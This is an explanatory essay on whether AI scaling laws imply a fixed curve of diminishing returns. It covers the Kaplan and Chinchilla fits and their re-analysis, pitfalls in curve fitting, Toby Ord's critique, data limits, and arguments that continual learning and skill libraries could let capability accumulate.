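# Does AI scaling follow a fixed curve of diminishing returns, or can capability be accumulated?

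## What a scaling law is and what "diminishing returns" means

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it and its number of parameters, or adjustable values. The best-known scaling laws for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, date from 2020 and 2022. In these laws, error falls smoothly but slowly as resources grow over many orders of magnitude. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

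Researchers and commentators disagree about what the laws imply for the future of AI. Some read them as a fixed curve of diminishing returns, on which each further improvement requires a multiple of the resources used for the one before. Others think the curve leaves out a model's ability to keep a skill it has learned, reuse it and combine it with other skills, so later gains may require fewer resources than the curve suggests. Both groups start from the same few equations, and much of their disagreement is about what those equations measure.

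### Loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with 0.01 it would be 4.6. Researchers average these losses over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and a lower average means better predictions.

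The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity. Perplexity is easier to picture. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, which is roughly the perplexity of guessing at random among seven equally likely tokens each time.

No model can bring its loss on ordinary text to zero. A sentence that begins "She opened the door and saw" can continue in thousands of ways, and even a perfect predictor could not be certain which one comes next. The loss such a predictor would still have is the irreducible loss. The rest of a real model's loss is its excess loss, the only part that more scale can remove.

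### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = k · x^(−p), or the same with a positive exponent. Its defining property is that multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by another fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. If p is 0.5, quadrupling x halves y, whether x goes from 1 to 4 or from one million to four million.

The number p is the exponent and k is the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − p · log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −p. Scaling plots therefore use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies by ten, so that the curve appears as a straight line. Changing the coefficient moves the line up or down, and changing the exponent changes its slope. A training method that improves only the coefficient therefore saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, whereas one that improves the exponent saves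 a larger fraction as scale grows.

The coefficients also depend on fairly arbitrary choices. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that theirs vary with the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning.

### The two founding studies

That paper, by a team mostly at OpenAI, shaped later research on scaling. The team trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied one thing at a time and recorded the loss. Loss depended strongly on scale and only slightly on the network's shape, such as whether it was deep and thin or shallow and wide. When only one resource was limited, loss followed a power law in that resource, with an exponent of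 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for efficiently allocated compute. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The team saw no deviation at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the trend must flatten before loss reaches zero.

They also estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. They therefore advised developers with more compute to use most of it on a bigger model and to stop training well before the model stopped improving. The next large models followed that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

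Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and data. In the first, they trained models of each size for several durations and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained a range of model sizes at each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. In the third, they fitted one equation to all the final losses. The estimated exponents relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. At the scales of the time, this came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

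The team then tested the claim by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything they measured, and their equation has been known as "the Chinchilla law" ever since.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all runs, so readings taken partway through a long run made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann's group added that most of the earlier models were very small, many under 100 million parameters, and that the trend curves slightly as models grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two later attempts to reconcile the results, by Porian and colleagues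 and by Pearce and Song, which pointed instead to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up much of a small model but little of a large one, so omitting them distorted the trend. Porian's group also tested the schedule explanation and rejected it, because they reached Chinchilla's allocation even with a constant learning rate.

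*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 to 1 only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run. The ratio also assumes a supply of fresh text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed dataset. The best total model size then kept growing with compute, and they extrapolated that it would reach about 7,000 times Chinchilla's figure for a very large budget and five trillion tokens.

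### The Chinchilla formula

The equation from the third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The sum of these two terms is the excess loss. A and B are coefficients, and a and b are exponents.

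The numbers the team published in 2022 turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the fit but had no access to the data, so they reconstructed it from a figure in the 2022 paper that showed each run as a coloured dot. They read model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour, which gave them 240 usable runs. Fitting the same equation to these runs produced noticeably different values.

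| Quantity | Original fit, 2022 | Re-fit, 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E, irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A, parameter coefficient | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| a, parameter exponent | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B, data coefficient | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| b, data exponent | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The re-fit also resolved an inconsistency in the original paper. The 2022 values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. With the new values, the equation gives about 20 too.

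### What ten times the compute buys

The formula has one exponent for parameters and one for data, but the argument about diminishing returns is usually about compute. The exponent for compute can be derived from those two in a few steps.

Training costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6 · N · D. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on 1% fewer tokens. The change shrinks the parameter penalty by about a% of its value and raises the data penalty by about b% of its value. The best split is the point at which the two effects cancel:

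a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of data as C^(a/(a+b)). When that model size goes back into A/N^a, the parameter penalty turns out to shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data penalty stays in fixed proportion to it, because of the balance condition, and so the whole excess loss obeys

excess loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

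The compute exponent, ab/(a+b), is lower than either a or b because additional compute has to cover both a bigger model and more text. If a and b are equal, the compute exponent is exactly half of either.

With the re-fitted values, the compute exponent is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies excess loss by 10^(−0.178), or about 0.66, which is a drop of about a third. Halving excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. With the original 2022 values, the exponent is 0.155, so excess loss drops by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

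For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the optimal model under the re-fitted law has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla. Its predicted loss is 1.97, which is 0.157 above the floor of 1.817. With ten times the budget, the predicted excess falls to 0.104 and the total to 1.92. That cuts the excess loss by a third but the total loss by under 3%, so quoting only one of these percentages can make the same result look impressive or negligible. In terms of perplexity, the blind guesser now chooses among 6.8 tokens instead of 7.2.

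Comparing exponents between the two founding studies can mislead in the same way. The compute exponent of 0.050 in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues looks more than three times worse than 0.178, but it describes total loss, in an equation with no floor. That equation predicts that total loss will fall by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, without limit. At Gopher's scale, this is a larger fall than the Chinchilla equation predicts. Halving the total loss would still take about a million times the compute, and the philosopher Toby Ord uses this kind of arithmetic when he reads these exponents as evidence of very poor returns. On the Chinchilla equation, no amount of compute would halve a loss of 1.97, because the floor is higher than half that value.

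### How a fit goes wrong

Fitting a curve with five free constants to a few hundred data points is risky, at least when the purpose is to forecast. Lilian Weng, formerly vice-president of safety research at OpenAI, illustrates the difficulty with a toy simulation in her June 2026 review of the field, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. An earlier survey, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), concludes that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law, and with it a study's conclusions.

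Much of the trouble with extrapolating a scaling law comes from misjudging its floor. Suppose the re-fitted Chinchilla law is exactly true. Well-allocated runs at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations then have losses of 2.55, 2.31 and 2.14. A researcher with only these three runs might put the floor at 1.69 instead of the true 1.82. A curve with that floor can pass through the first and last points and miss the middle one by less than 0.4%, which would look like an excellent fit on a plot. But its compute exponent is 0.14 instead of 0.18, because a lower floor leaves more excess loss at every point and makes the excess appear to shrink more slowly. Extrapolated to 10^28 operations, the curve predicts a loss of 1.75, while the true value is 1.84. The researcher would expect to reach 1.84 with about 500 times less compute than it actually takes.

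The mistaken curve has the worse exponent but makes the more optimistic forecast, because its floor is lower. An exponent is therefore a poor guide to how optimistic or pessimistic a forecast is unless it is read together with the floor fitted alongside it.

Real data behave similarly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that matched the runs at least as well as the procedure's own. They extended each curve to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread reflects poor optimisation, so they also built a search that rules out regions of the possible values until any remaining fit is guaranteed to be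 not much better than the best one found. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75.

The optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the best-fitting values, can also introduce errors. The usual method starts from a grid of initial guesses, adjusts each one to reduce the misfit, and keeps the best result. It cannot tell whether a better one lies elsewhere. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that with a grid close to the standard one, the resulting misfit was between 2% and 180% larger than the minimum. In the original Chinchilla fit, the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as Besiroglu and colleagues report and the original team confirmed. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The same mistake produced error bars so narrow that about 600,000 training runs would have been needed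 to justify them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

A narrow range of scales makes all of this worse. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines separately to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best runs and got different projections from each, so a line fitted only to small models would have misled them about large ones. The form of the equation matters too. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one that combines the two penalties as Kaplan's team did. The two formulas predict almost equally well far outside the fitted range when they are fitted to a full grid of runs, but when they are fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection from the same grid, Chinchilla's error there is about six times the other formula's.

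Chinchilla's allocation rule deserves a good deal more confidence than any long extrapolation of the loss curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbed the original analysis in a range of ways and found that its advice on allocation held up. That advice depends on the balance between the exponents a and b, which the data determine fairly well. The re-fit puts the exponent for the best model size at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. A forecast of the loss at a thousand times today's compute depends on the floor and on the absolute size of the exponents, which the data determine much less precisely.

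### Three claims under one name

"Diminishing returns" can mean that each extra unit of compute reduces loss by less than the last. This is true by construction of every scaling law mentioned so far. Starting from Gopher's budget, the first tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by 0.053 on the re-fitted law. The next reduces it by 0.035 and takes ten times as much additional compute, so each operation in the second step reduces loss by about a fifteenth as much, on average, as one in the first. The law predicts this decline, so it doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase for a harsher special case, in which a developer enlarges only the model or only the dataset. The one left unchanged then limits improvement, and enlarging the other further barely reduces loss.

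People also say "diminishing returns" when they mean that results have fallen short of the fitted curve. For example, a laboratory might train a model with ten times the compute, expect a loss of 1.92 and get 1.95. To support the claim that the law has broken, the laboratory has to compare its result with a forecast made beforehand. Even then, the forecast may be wrong, because equally good fits can diverge widely. A plot of total loss on logarithmic axes can also make the law seem broken when it holds. Only the excess loss, the part above the floor, follows a straight line on those axes, so the curve for total loss bends as it nears the floor even if every run matches the law exactly.

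In business and policy debates, "diminishing returns" more often means that a model's usefulness to people grows more slowly than spending. Equations for loss don't include usefulness, and the two can be only loosely connected. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla's loss on a sample of ordinary web text, measured in bits per byte, was about 3.5% lower. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is only one pair of models, and loss could also keep falling without people finding much use for the improvement. Judging the value of a given drop in loss therefore requires evidence about tasks.

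Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a person who expects rapid progress can grant that each additional unit of compute reduces loss by less, but think that a given reduction becomes more valuable as loss falls. A sceptic can accept that every model so far has landed on the curve and still doubt that the next one will be worth its cost. In public argument, people often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported another, and much of the apparent disagreement about scaling comes from this.

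Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether the curve is fixed or better methods can change its slope. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training methods should aim to raise the exponents, which assumes that this is possible. The second is whether capability follows the curve, so that slow gains in loss mean slow gains in what models can do. The third is whether what a model has already learned can make the next thing easier to learn.

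## The case that scaling is a fixed diminishing curve

People who hold this view usually accept the scaling laws but dispute that the laws are good news. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the fullest version of the argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought.

### Ord's argument

Ord begins by granting that scaling worked. Before the 2020s, most researchers were looking for better designs, and few thought size alone would be enough. GPT-3 then wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2 and seemed to have learned concepts GPT-2 lacked. Laboratories began to publish graphs of performance rising steadily with compute.

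OpenAI published one of these graphs with o1, a reasoning model it announced in September 2024. The graph plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for elite high-school students, against compute. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line, but only the compute axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing compute. Computer scientists usually take that pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in use. Ord likens it to brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution in turn.

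Ord finds the same pattern in OpenAI's main series of models. Training took about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times more at each step. Each model was clearly better than the last. But Ord points out that in most areas of life, people would expect an improvement after multiplying their resources by 70, and if every further improvement needed another 70-fold increase, they would conclude that the approach was failing to scale.

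His central calculation uses the compute exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, accuracy rises as compute to the power 0.050, which is the twentieth root. Turned around, this gives the compute C needed for a given accuracy a:

C = k · a^20

Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In the original graph, loss also halves, from 6 to 3, as compute grows by a factor of a million. By the same calculation, the data required grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th. Ord acknowledges that these relations are polynomial, which is better than the exponential growth in the o1 graph. But computer scientists rarely see powers higher than 3 in practice, and he thinks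 few of them would call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew as the 20th power.

He also explains why the graphs look so encouraging. Their axes are cropped and stretched so the line runs from corner to corner, which makes its steepness on the page meaningless. The horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude, while the vertical axes cover only about half of one.

Ord argues that better algorithms don't remove the diminishing returns, because they lower only the constant k and don't change the exponent. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these made effective compute, which adjusts for the efficiency of the methods, grow about twelvefold a year. On Ord's account, after a year of better methods,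 a given accuracy takes a third as much compute, but doubling that accuracy still multiplies the compute needed by a million. He doesn't test the assumption that new methods leave the exponent unchanged, and other researchers dispute it.

He concludes that AI has progressed impressively over time but poorly per unit of resources. He calls the smoothness of the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

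### Measuring from the floor

The million-fold figure fairly describes the part of the graph where loss falls from 6 to 3, but it is a much less reliable guide to the future because it treats the whole loss as removable by compute, when part of it is irreducible. In an interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord applied the million-fold figure to halving "this error that's remaining". If he meant the error that scale can still remove, known as the excess loss, halving it takes far less than a million times the compute.

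If a quantity shrinks as C^(−p), where C is compute, halving it takes 2^(1/p) times as much compute. For excess loss, p is 0.178 with the values that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted and 0.155 with the original values from Hoffmann and colleagues. Measuring accuracy by excess loss changes the exponent in Ord's equation from 20 to 1/p.

| Fit | What is halved | Compute exponent | Compute multiplied by | Power in Ord's equation |
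|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Excess loss | 0.155 | about 88 | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Excess loss | 0.178 | about 49 | 5.6 |

The correction changes the meaning of Ord's other example too. A 70-fold increase in compute, the size of one GPT generation, leaves 47% of the excess loss on the re-fitted values and 52% on the original ones. Each generation thus bought roughly one halving of the loss that scale could still remove, if OpenAI divided its compute well between model size and data. (For GPT-3 it did not, by Chinchilla's standard.)

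Ord also concludes that the Chinchilla results make the outlook for scaling worse. On logarithmic axes, the curve of the lowest loss at each level of compute becomes shallower, so each improvement needs more compute than a power law would predict. But a floor on the loss produces this bend even when the excess loss above it follows a power law. On the re-fitted formula, the local slope of total loss is about 0.067 at 10^19 operations, 0.038 at 10^21 and 0.027 at 10^22, while the exponent for excess loss never changes. The bend is therefore no evidence that excess loss is becoming harder to reduce than a power law implies. Hoffmann and colleagues did find one curve that their formula cannot produce, in the relation between compute and the best model size. It affects how a developer should divide a compute budget, but has little bearing on how much compute a lower loss requires.

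Ord can reasonably reply that nobody has observed the floor. Researchers infer it from the fit, and it may be specific to one kind of model and one collection of text, with no connection to the unpredictability of language. The size of the correction depends on the floor, and without one Ord's figure of a million would stand. He is also right that the Chinchilla formula is the more pessimistic one about total loss. Using the re-fitted values and starting from Gopher's compute, a million-fold increase would remove about 91% of the excess loss but reduce total loss by only 7%, from 1.97 to 1.83. Judging whether that 0.14 is trivial or contains most of what people want from a model requires looking at capabilities.

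Returns still diminish after the correction. A power of 5.6 is well above the 3 that Ord treats as the usual limit in practice. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations, halving the excess loss once would take about 10^27 operations, a second halving about 5 × 10^28 and a third more than 2 × 10^30. But the correction does change how much a large increase in compute can achieve. Ord's essay collection *The Scaling Series* puts the growth in pretraining compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. By his arithmetic, that increase halves total loss once, whereas the two Chinchilla fits imply that it halves excess loss between three and three and a half times.

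The correction also helps explain how progress could feel fast on such a shallow curve. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the estimates Ord cites, excess loss halves in about 1.6 to 1.8 years. His pessimism then depends heavily on how long the inputs can keep growing at near that rate.

### Running short of inputs

In "AI scaling myths," a 2024 essay on their blog AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that growth in training data might be near its end. They wrote that companies were already using all the readily available text. YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video that could be transcribed, but much of it has little or no speech. They estimated that the transcripts would come to far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, and that removing duplicates and poor material would cut the amount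 by at least another factor of ten. More data can always be found, they argued, but at a rising price, especially once copyright holders ask for payment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also did not think that data generated by models would fill the gap. Developers mostly used this synthetic data to fix specific weaknesses, for example in mathematics or in languages with little text online. AlphaGo's successors had learned Go entirely by playing against themselves, but Go is a closed system with clear rules. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a similar method might work for computer programming but did not expect it to work for most other tasks.

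They also warned against assuming that a trend will continue because it has been smooth. Computer processors' clock speeds rose for decades, then stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and achieved too little. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s as airlines came to value fuel economy over speed. Neither change was visible in the earlier trend. They wrote that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over, and that the decision to stop would be a commercial one.

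Ord takes the curve for loss seriously and finds it discouraging. Narayanan and Kapoor think the curve is nearly irrelevant to users, who care about new abilities, and that no known law governs when those appear. If they are right, a smooth fall in loss cannot guarantee further breakthroughs, but a slow fall is also poor evidence against breakthroughs. This weakens Ord's case as much as the optimists'.

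Within months, reports from the laboratories seemed to support the sceptics. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late-2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the main ones. Anonymous OpenAI employees told reporters that the company's next model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI had tried pretraining Orion partly on synthetic data and found that this made it too similar to earlier models. Google staff described disappointing results for the next Gemini, despite more data and compute. At Anthropic, the largest Claude 3.5 model was late and, according to people inside the company, worse than they had expected given its size and cost.

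The heads of AI companies disagreed about whether scaling was reaching its limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign that progress was levelling off, though he added that it could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another laboratory, said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that an age of discovery had returned.

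These reports are weaker evidence against the scaling laws than they seemed. The employees were comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, and none of the reports compared a measured loss with a forecast made before training. The scaling laws predict a smaller improvement for Orion, which OpenAI released in 2025 as GPT-4.5. Ord puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, whereas GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. On the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removes 53% of GPT-3's excess loss, and the next tenfold increase in compute removes a further 16% of that original amount. The second fall in loss is therefore about 30% as large as the first, so employees hoping for an improvement as large as GPT-4's would have been disappointed even if the law held perfectly.

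Ord similarly suggests in *The Scaling Series* that the scaling laws may still hold but developers can no longer exploit them by rapidly enlarging pretraining, perhaps because good text is running out. He notes that OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* instead argues that pretraining stalled because companies did not have enough compute, or enough of it in one place, to enlarge pretraining while also serving customers and running experiments. OpenAI wanted a better model by the summer of 2025 and could get one sooner by training GPT-5 to reason, with less pretraining than its predecessor. On this account, pretraining could start growing again once chips were less scarce.

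By February 2026, Ord had made his position more precise. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) records him as broadly neutral on whether the official scaling laws will continue to hold. But he thought the strategy of adding more chips to get more useful models was losing effectiveness for pretraining, and would soon do so for reinforcement learning and for inference, the computation a model performs while answering. Each has its own S-curve, on which progress is fast and then levels off. New kinds of scaling might keep arriving, so that the curves combine into a long rise, as happened with computer chips under Moore's law. But nobody can count on that, and Ord roughly guessed that scaling would matter about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. He expected appreciable slowing only from 2027 onwards, partly because laboratories could still expand reinforcement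 learning perhaps a hundredfold, so events up to the end of 2026 cannot refute him.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response on the forum LessWrong, challenges the argument about stacked curves. Someone making the same argument in 2023, when pretraining was losing momentum, would have missed both reinforcement learning and inference scaling. The response adds that even if spending levelled off, effective compute would continue to grow each year by a factor of about 3 from better algorithms and 1.4 from better hardware. Together, these gains would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. On the Chinchilla fits, that would halve excess loss roughly every three years, provided that algorithms kept improving at that pace without the growing budgets that have paid for much of the research.

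Concern about data has outlasted the alarm over Orion. A commentary in The Living Library on the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, highlights leading researchers' worry about "peak data" and projections that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of new text need not stop scaling immediately, because developers can train on the same text repeatedly, as Vegesna and colleagues did.

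The most authoritative recent statement of the argument that scaling is limited by its inputs comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main conclusions of the panel's November 2026 report. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is now meeting limits in data and compute, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel considers compute for the most advanced models too expensive and expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

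None of this requires the exponent to have changed. A developer who cannot obtain more data or afford more compute stops moving along the curve, whatever its slope. The panel also does not expect AI itself to stall. It lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming even though people thought it couldn't, and it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. The progress in those fields also counts against a suspicion Narayanan and Kapoor raised in 2024, that language models might be able to do little beyond the tasks in their training data.

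### What a better model is worth

Ord's largest concession, in *The Scaling Paradox*, is that the benefits of AI may grow much faster than the usual measures of its quality. A small improvement in accuracy might make a system reliable enough for a job that nobody trusted it with before. If financial returns grew faster than the resources spent, investment would have increasing returns even though improvements in loss had diminishing ones, which could explain why a few companies each spend as much as they can. Profits from one model would pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out. In the extreme case where AI could replace more than half of human labour, even enormous training costs might be worth paying.

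The evidence for such returns was thin when Ord came back to the subject in the 2026 discussion. Another participant, Ben West, pointed to two OpenAI graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. West also described a simple way to value progress, in which doubling the length of the tasks a model can do doubles the value of its work. That would not make up for compute costs that more than double. He thought this too crude, and asked what was known about how value changes with capability. Ord doubted that the graphs showed this. If compute drove revenue, the two would have to stay almost exactly proportional despite changes in training methods, prices and competition. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices to match its investment. The AI100 panel is also unconvinced.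 Constantin reports its verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way", since the effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Ord does not think the curve limits all possible learning systems. People acquire general intelligence without reading the entire internet, so a far more efficient way of learning must exist. If someone discovered such a method that computers could run, he writes, the data centres built for today's methods would already be available to run it, and capabilities might jump.

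## The case that capability can be accumulated

Each point on a scaling plot comes from a separate training run that began with random weights (parameters). None of the models behind the Chinchilla law built on what another had learned. A developer who moves along the curve this way has to teach every new model grammar, arithmetic and the capital of France again. The curve shows how much compute a given capability takes when each model starts from nothing. Even if every number in it is right, much of that compute could be avoidable.

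Some researchers think AI systems can progress by accumulation, which means keeping what they have learned so that later learning or later tasks require fewer resources. People, firms and sciences already do this. A student who knows algebra learns calculus faster than one who doesn't, a company keeps its tools and manuals when staff leave, and chemists do not rediscover the elements before each experiment. Stored knowledge that is never used does not meet this definition.

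Learning also builds on itself within a single training run, but the fitted curve already reflects any savings from this. The dispute is about what can carry over from one run to the next, or from one task to the next after training.

### Where a system could keep what it learns

One place capability can accumulate is in a model's weights. Developers already train pretrained models further, for example with reinforcement learning, but they freeze the weights at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that further learning is hard because a neural network spreads its knowledge across shared weights, so adjusting them for new material can overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing old material in with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones.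 According to the article, these extra weights can make small changes to what a model knows, but teaching it a very different subject would take an unwieldy number of them.

A system can also keep what it learns outside the weights, in notes, working code or written procedures that it looks up when needed. A store of reusable procedures is called a skill library. New entries do not overwrite old ones, and people can read and correct the entries. But the model has to find the right entry and apply it properly.

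Combining skills a model already has requires no new storage. A model that has learned Python and the tax rules may be able to write a tax program even if its training data included none. If skills combine freely, each new skill adds to what the model can do with all the others.

### Learning from experience

Two reinforcement learning researchers wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025): David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on Go, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They agree with the sceptics that progress from imitating people is slowing as useful human data runs out. They propose replacing that data with what an agent generates by acting and observing what happens. Unlike a fixed collection of text, this data improves as the agent does.

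Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In the essay, the two argue for accumulation when they discuss what they call "streams". When they wrote, a language model typically answered a question and carried little or nothing over to the next conversation. They want agents that learn continuously for years, as animals do. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice. A science agent might run experiments over a long period to develop a new material.

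Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents of this type mastered games and simulations with clear scores but never progressed to open-ended problems. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised the same difficulty about Go. Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many measurable results, such as exam marks, heart rates and energy use, and that an agent could learn from a mixture of them chosen to suit its user's goal. They also concede that physical experience takes time to gather, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials.

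AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can produce its own training data when a computer can check the answers, but much weaker evidence that capability can be accumulated. A hundred million proofs is a lot of practice, and the essay does not compare the resources the program needed for later problems with those it needed for earlier ones.

Both men have since co-founded companies, which differ on what learning to carry over. Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. An agent trained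 that way might accumulate a great deal of its own experience, but it starts without anything that existing models have learned from people.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view after growing frustrated with using the models himself. By the middle of 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and kept hiring people. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) attributes this to the models' lack of continual learning, which is the ability to keep improving with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model could not improve in that way, however much he adjusted its instructions.

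He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, no matter how good the notes became.

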